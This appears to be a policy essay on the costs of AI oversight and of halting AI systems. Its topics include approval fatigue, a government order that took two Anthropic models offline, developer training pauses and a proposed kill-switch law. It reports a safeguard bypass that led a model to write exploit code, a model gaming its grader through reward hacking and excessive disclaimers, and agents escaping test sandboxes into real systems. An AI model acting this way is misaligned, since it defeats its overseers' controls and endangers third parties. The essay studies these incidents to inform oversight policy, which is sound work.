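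The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and another wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had spelled those interests out. They did this without being threatened, which suggests that removing punishment wouldn't be enough in an organisation whose staff have already absorbed its priorities.

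Overseers can also miss errors because the machine influences what they see. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Explaining the AI's suggestions doesn't reliably solve this. In another study, 220 clinicians received antidepressant recommendations and chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

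Time also limits oversight. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, how the AI had reached its marks and where it tended to go wrong, and they wanted to talk to other overseers. The workshops were too small to show how common these wishes are, but a person with 15 seconds per decision could do little more than glance at each one.

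*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) combines these requirements in a broader framework. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The human factors in the framework include skill and motivation, and the organisational ones include time, resources and clear responsibilities. The paper also warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Those people then become the moral crumple zone described in the previous section.

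Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects individual reports in real time. Someone else should monitor many reports for patterns and redesign or retrain the system if necessary, and a compliance officer should enforce the rules. Layered oversight would have suited Robodebt much better than asking each employee to catch each false debt. It would still have failed if people in the upper layers had ignored the staff below them, as senior officials ignored Taylor.

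### How often people interrupt AI agents

Programmers who supervise AI agents have a much easier time stopping them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often users interrupted Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software on a user's behalf. A turn is the work Claude does between one instruction and the next. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. If turns were independent, a new user would have about a 40 per cent chance of stopping it at least once in ten turns, and an experienced user about a 61 per cent chance.

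Experienced users also checked less beforehand. New users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used the tool for about 750 sessions. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Some of the difference may have other causes, since people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions probably trust it more than those who give up, and may give it harder work.

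Most of these interruptions were for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, in about a third of cases, was to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked. Others stopped it because it was slow or doing too much. A programmer who interrupts an agent loses a minute or two, can restart it at once, and usually doesn't have to explain the decision. The high rate resembles that of the water-repair crews, who often handed over jobs because nobody minded. We can't infer much from it about how often an employee would halt an agent handling a thousand customers' orders.

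In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the proposed actions may well have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

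Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, a careful check takes 20 seconds, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A conscientious overseer would spend more than an hour a day checking and find, on average, one harmful request in a five-day week. Someone who clicked "approve" without reading would save over five hours a week and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. After several weeks without an incident, a manager might reasonably ask the careful employee why they were so slow.

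Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. An overseer who hasn't written code for a year may no longer notice a bad change. Where companies use people's responses to train later models, careless approvals could even train a later model to treat a harmful action as acceptable. The paper recommends pausing deliberately at important decisions, rotating overseers to protect their attention, and regularly practicing the underlying skills. Its argument draws on earlier research, and it did not test these measures, each of which takes up working time at the employer's expense.

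In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code would require models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web.

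That is a sensible minimum for the technology, but it leaves the employer to decide who is authorised and how to treat them. An employee who stops an agent halfway through transferring a company's records may have to work out which ones have moved, explain the delay to customers and admit that the agent might have been doing nothing wrong. A company could make stopping easier by having agents save their progress regularly, so that someone can check the work and resume it.

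### When a human check does harm

Encouraging overseers to intervene more often doesn't always improve decisions. Gaube and colleagues note that people can introduce errors and biases of their own, so good oversight has to limit the harm from interventions as well as from the AI. Suppose an AI gets 950 decisions right out of 1,000. Its overseer corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes but also wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct decisions, which adds about 48 new mistakes and raises the total from 50 to about 68. With 30 corrections, the overseer reduces the total only if they wrongly change fewer than about 3 per cent of the correct decisions.

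The needless overrides could also harm people. A Polish adviser who moved a client into the wrong category could deprive them of useful help, and a biased adviser might do this more often to some groups than to others. A low override rate is therefore desirable where a system is accurate and its overseers have little to add, but the rate can also be low because overseers are too busy or too frightened to object.

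In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that requiring a human check can then make matters worse, because it gives governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and lets them blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

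Green's argument fits Robodebt well. Checking individual notices could not have made the averaging method lawful, and the staff who nominally reviewed them made the scheme look more careful than it was. A public review of the method might have stopped it before it raised any debts, if the department had disclosed its legal advice. The argument is weaker where a system is generally sound but occasionally fails in ways nobody predicted, because a person watching at the time might catch failures that approval in advance can't.

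The evidence Green demands would also help explain low override rates. Before relying on overseers, an organisation could slip known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they correct. It could then show the same cases to similar staff who have no targets to meet and won't have to defend their answers. If the second group caught many more errors, the overseers probably lacked time or feared the consequences of objecting. If both groups missed the errors, protecting overseers more wouldn't help much, and the organisation would need to give them better information or use a better system.

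## Who pays when an AI developer pauses training or withdraws a model?

Only a developer or a government can withdraw a model from everyone at once or delay the training of the next one. Both happened in 2026. The US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI each interrupted their own work over safety problems. The halts delayed the developers' work and probably reduced their sales, and some of the burden also fell on customers who had no say. A developer that pauses alone also risks letting its rivals overtake it.

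### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

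Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm that Friday barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued it using its powers over exports, Kahn (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

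The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that people could bypass the model's guardrails, according to Fortune (2026), but Anthropic said that their letter gave no details of the threat. The best argument for the order is that a model with dangerous capabilities had just gone on sale worldwide, and nobody yet knew the extent of the bypass. A short halt can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely, if that harm would be very large.

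Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said that the bypass was narrow, that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a flaw, almost no leading developer could release anything new. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

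Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable was probably needless, because an attacker could have used another model. But the evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them. The government may have had information it didn't share.

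On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

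### Who paid for 19 days offline

Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it lost. A halt soon after a release is expensive because new models bring in most of the company's revenue. According to its share prospectus, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of revenue in a recent quarter. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, 19 days offline takes away about a tenth of its main earning period. Anthropic probably lost less than a tenth of the revenue for that period, because its older models stayed on sale and many customers could go back to them.

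Customers who had started using Fable that week had to change their plans without warning. Organisations using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems went without it for two weeks, so an order meant to prevent hacking also took a tool from people who defend against it. Amazon probably lost a little as well, because it owns shares in Anthropic and resells its models, though the researchers who found the bypass presumably didn't bear the consequences themselves.

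Some users were still worse off after the models came back. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to an older model, so programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute get worse answers to some of their questions.

The officials who ordered the halt bore almost none of this. Operators often have too little reason to stop a process, but an official who orders a company to stop may have too little reason to hold back. These officials would have faced severe criticism if hackers had used Fable to attack a hospital, but a needless withdrawal brought their department little more than two weeks of negotiation and some bad press. That doesn't show that they acted carelessly, but somebody should check whether the evidence justifies an order like this, because such mild consequences alone won't make officials cautious.

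A more selective stop would have cost less, since Anthropic could have kept serving American customers if it had been able to verify nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. But checking every user's passport would be an ongoing expense and would reduce users' privacy, and it would save money only if there were another such order, which may never happen.

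### Halts that developers chose

Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped some of their own work in 2026. Most of these halts were in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and receives rewards for succeeding.

| Developer | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A training run, which it rewound to an earlier point | Three days of training discarded |
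| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, date not given | Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month |
| Anthropic, after incidents disclosed in July | Higher-risk training environments and some security tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |

The February halt is the clearest case of a developer acting before anything had gone badly wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff noticed that a model was learning to please its grader instead of doing its tasks. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one, and it earned rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Developers save copies of a model during training, so Anthropic could return to a copy from before the problem,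 an easier restart than a reactor operator would face. Anthropic lost three days of computing and had to fix the environments.

By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company avoids because it could teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Like Google's error-budget freezes, the pause stopped people from adding new problems while they fixed the old ones.

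Human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether those reviewers were under pressure to keep training going or made mistakes.

Security took people away from other work too. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3 per cent of the staff it had in September, to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. A company can bear the lost product work more easily than a single engineer can, and nobody had to argue for neglecting their own product because the company had told whole teams to do it.

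The summer pauses came after harm had happened. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also reached real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Those sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Nobody stopped them because nobody was watching; Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact.

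Both companies responded by adding automatic stops. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's new monitoring should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. As with Toyota's cord, nobody has to take the blame for halting an expensive training run.

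### What a month's delay might cost

None of these companies has given a figure for the cost of a pause. In its prospectus, published in October, Anthropic says it delayed pre-training of its new model to better protect the model against theft. It warns investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent on the previous quarter, or about 13 per cent a month. If a pause had delayed all of that growth by a month, revenue for the quarter would have been about 12 per cent lower, a loss of $2 billion. That is a rough upper limit. The true loss must be much lower, because existing models continued to sell and a model in pre-training doesn't earn anything yet.

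The cost of a pause also depends on whether revenue is delayed or lost. An oil company that delays pumping still has the oil, but an AI developer that releases a model a month late may lose customers to another company's model, and some won't come back. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive.

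Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, from 145 per cent to 45, but the pauses do not explain this. Customers disliked several of its models, and OpenAI, which had also paused, released a strong one. Thezvi also mentions complaints about Anthropic's decision to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch people who bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this decision carried real costs with customers. Such a permanent precaution may well cost more than a pause of a few weeks.

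### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A company's directors can have formal authority to change its course and still fail to use it. In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, while investors such as Microsoft had no vote. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Investors pressed the board to take him back, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal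 in doubt. By the night of 21 November Altman was returning, and three of the four directors soon left the board.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had full formal authority but very little real authority. Nobody overruled its decision by a vote, but the board could not sustain it because the staff could move to another company within days and take most of what made OpenAI valuable with them.

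But OpenAI's board was not trying to halt training when it dismissed Sam Altman, so the episode is only indirect evidence about pauses. According to OpenAI's summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and didn't arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board also explained its decision badly. Employees might accept a short pause with a clear reason more readily than the sudden loss of a popular chief executive, especially if the pause doesn't threaten the value of their shares.

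Anthropic's founders are harder to remove. As Thezvi explains, they jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board. Shareholders angry about a pause can sell their shares but can't easily replace the managers who ordered it. This should reduce the personal risk to Anthropic's leaders of ordering a pause. If the trust wants a pause and the founders don't, this arrangement doesn't help the trust much, because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

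### Why it is expensive to pause alone

Even a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss has to think about competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers of equal size are each considering a one-month pause. A developer that pauses alone loses $2 billion, of which $1.5 billion goes to its rival as customers switch. If both pause, customers have no rival to switch to, and each developer loses only $0.5 billion. A pause also lowers the risk of a serious accident that would hurt both companies. That reduction in risk is worth $0.4 billion to each developer if one pauses and $1 billion to each if both do.

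| | The rival pauses | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $1.6 billion |
| The developer carries on | Gains $1.9 billion | Gains nothing |

Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both paused than if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is worse than the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, in which one volunteer could solve everyone's problem, because one developer's pause leaves the other's models as dangerous as before.

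Payments between companies could help. Suppose a developer that carries on while its rival pauses has to pay that rival the $1.5 billion it gains from the pause, much as British railway companies compensate each other for delays. It would then gain only $0.4 billion by carrying on, compared with $0.5 billion by pausing too, so neither would want to break a joint pause. A developer that paused alone would still lose $0.1 billion, so somebody would have to persuade both to pause at the same time.

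### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic once promised to bear the cost of a pause by itself. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it pledged to halt training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when investors valued it at about $380 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME magazine report, says that regular risk reports and safety roadmaps replaced the pledge. One goal in Anthropic's current roadmap is to propose a way for policymakers to manage AI risks across the whole industry.

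The new policy still allows for delay. TIME reported that Anthropic would hold back development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Requiring a lead makes some sense, because a developer three months ahead can pause for one month and still be ahead, while a developer in third place would lose ground without making the leading model any safer.

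Such a promise is weak because its condition may rarely apply. None of the three largest American developers has kept its lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak. If the three are roughly level, each can honestly say that it isn't clearly ahead, so the promise would bind none of them even if all three made it. The people who judge whether the condition applies also run the company that would lose money by pausing.

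Anthropic has behaved better since February than a cynic would predict from its change of policy, delaying training and freezing changes although the policy didn't require it to. But these were limited pauses to fix particular problems, and the company knew roughly what it had to do to resume. It would be much harder to stop because a model was too capable and there was no known fix.

### Proposals to pause together

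In June, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic proposed that leading developers agree on a way to slow down or pause together. It argued that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less, according to an account from Fudan University. The company also admitted that a joint pause would be hard to enforce, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*).

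With the invented figures above, a developer that secretly carried on during a joint pause would make $1.4 billion more than one that kept its word. If inspectors caught half of those who cheated, the penalty would have to exceed $2.8 billion to remove the financial incentive to cheat.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* later gave the number as over 1,300. According to Nolan, the signatories asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of advanced AI if necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

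An employee who demands a slowdown alone may look disloyal, but one of the more than a thousand people who signed the letter, including senior leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, probably has much less to fear. The letter was also easy to support because it asked for a mechanism and didn't commit anybody to pausing. Its request for government involvement makes sense because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products could break competition law. This is presumably why Anthropic has called for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

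In September, Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models. Critics have asked why Anthropic doesn't do more on its own. Thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators without waiting for others, but wanted almost every other measure to apply to the whole industry. He also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A company has to use its prospectus to warn investors about what could reduce their profits, so it is a poor place to look for promises of sacrifice. Even so, a company that tells the public that slowing down is urgent and tells investors that it must keep releasing models has a conflict to resolve.

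Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that neither company was actually stopping.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for pausing first. It imagines Anthropic pausing for three months, putting all its resources into safety and letting outsiders verify this. By comparison, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its research computing to safety in a sample week in July. The post argues that Anthropic's earlier decision not to release a model with strong hacking skills changed the political debate, and that a pause would send a stronger signal.

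This could be right, but it depends on how others respond. In the invented example, a developer that goes first gains $0.5 billion if its rival follows and loses $1.6 billion if it doesn't. It should go first only if its rival is more than 76 per cent likely to follow. A developer that gave more weight to the public's safety would accept worse odds. Nobody has good evidence about the odds. Anthropic disclosed a pause within weeks of OpenAI's, but both companies had discovered similar failures, so one may not have been copying the other.

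A joint pause would also let companies outside the agreement catch up. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leading American developers all paused for three months and nobody else did, they would lose most of that lead. A joint pause would therefore be much easier to sustain if it were short or if Chinese developers took part.

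### The AI Kill Switch Act and SB 1047

A law can spread the cost by making every large developer obey the same rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 that would let the federal government order a halt. California's legislature passed a bill with a different approach, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

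| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer, or a court if the state's attorney general sued |
| When | After a serious incident defined in the bill | Under conditions that the developer had to write down in advance |
| What the developer must be able to stop | Use of the model | Use and training of the model |
| Treatment of the cost | The response must be proportionate; officials must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules | The developer had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
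| Compensation for a needless halt | None | None |
| Status | Not enacted | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to be able to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order these steps after finding that an incident had occurred, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that officials wouldn't have a switch of their own.

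A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company with a good objection could lose a week of sales before it got a reply. It could then go to a federal appeals court.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $183 million a day in the third quarter, so for any model that brought in more than about 11 per cent of that, paying the fine would cost less than losing the sales. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

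The bill might not have covered the Fable withdrawal. Researchers had got that model to find software flaws, which is not on the bill's list of incidents, so the government would still have needed its export powers. The bill also excludes events during structured testing, though lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion still applies once agents have broken out of the test, as OpenAI's did. The bill deals with access to finished systems and doesn't mention training, so it might do little about dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to stop training as well.

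Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) called the bill a possible knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. Reason's other objections are stronger. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who should order a halt, what it should switch off and when it is justified. The bill names the official, but the word "proportionate" leaves that person a great deal of discretion.

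SB 1047 relied more on the developer's judgement. It would have made companies write down, before training a very large model, the conditions under which they would shut it down, as Chevron did for leaks after the Richmond fire. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to build a way to shut a model down. The federal bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

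Under the federal bill, the Secretary would have to explain every order to Congress, but wouldn't have to explain a decision not to issue one. This requirement may deter some needless halts, but it could make an official hesitate when a halt is needed. Congress could ask for a report on both kinds of decision. It could also make the large developers pay into a fund that compensates customers when an ordered halt proves needless. Fully compensating the developers as well would be a mistake, because it would give them less reason to release models that don't need to be withdrawn.
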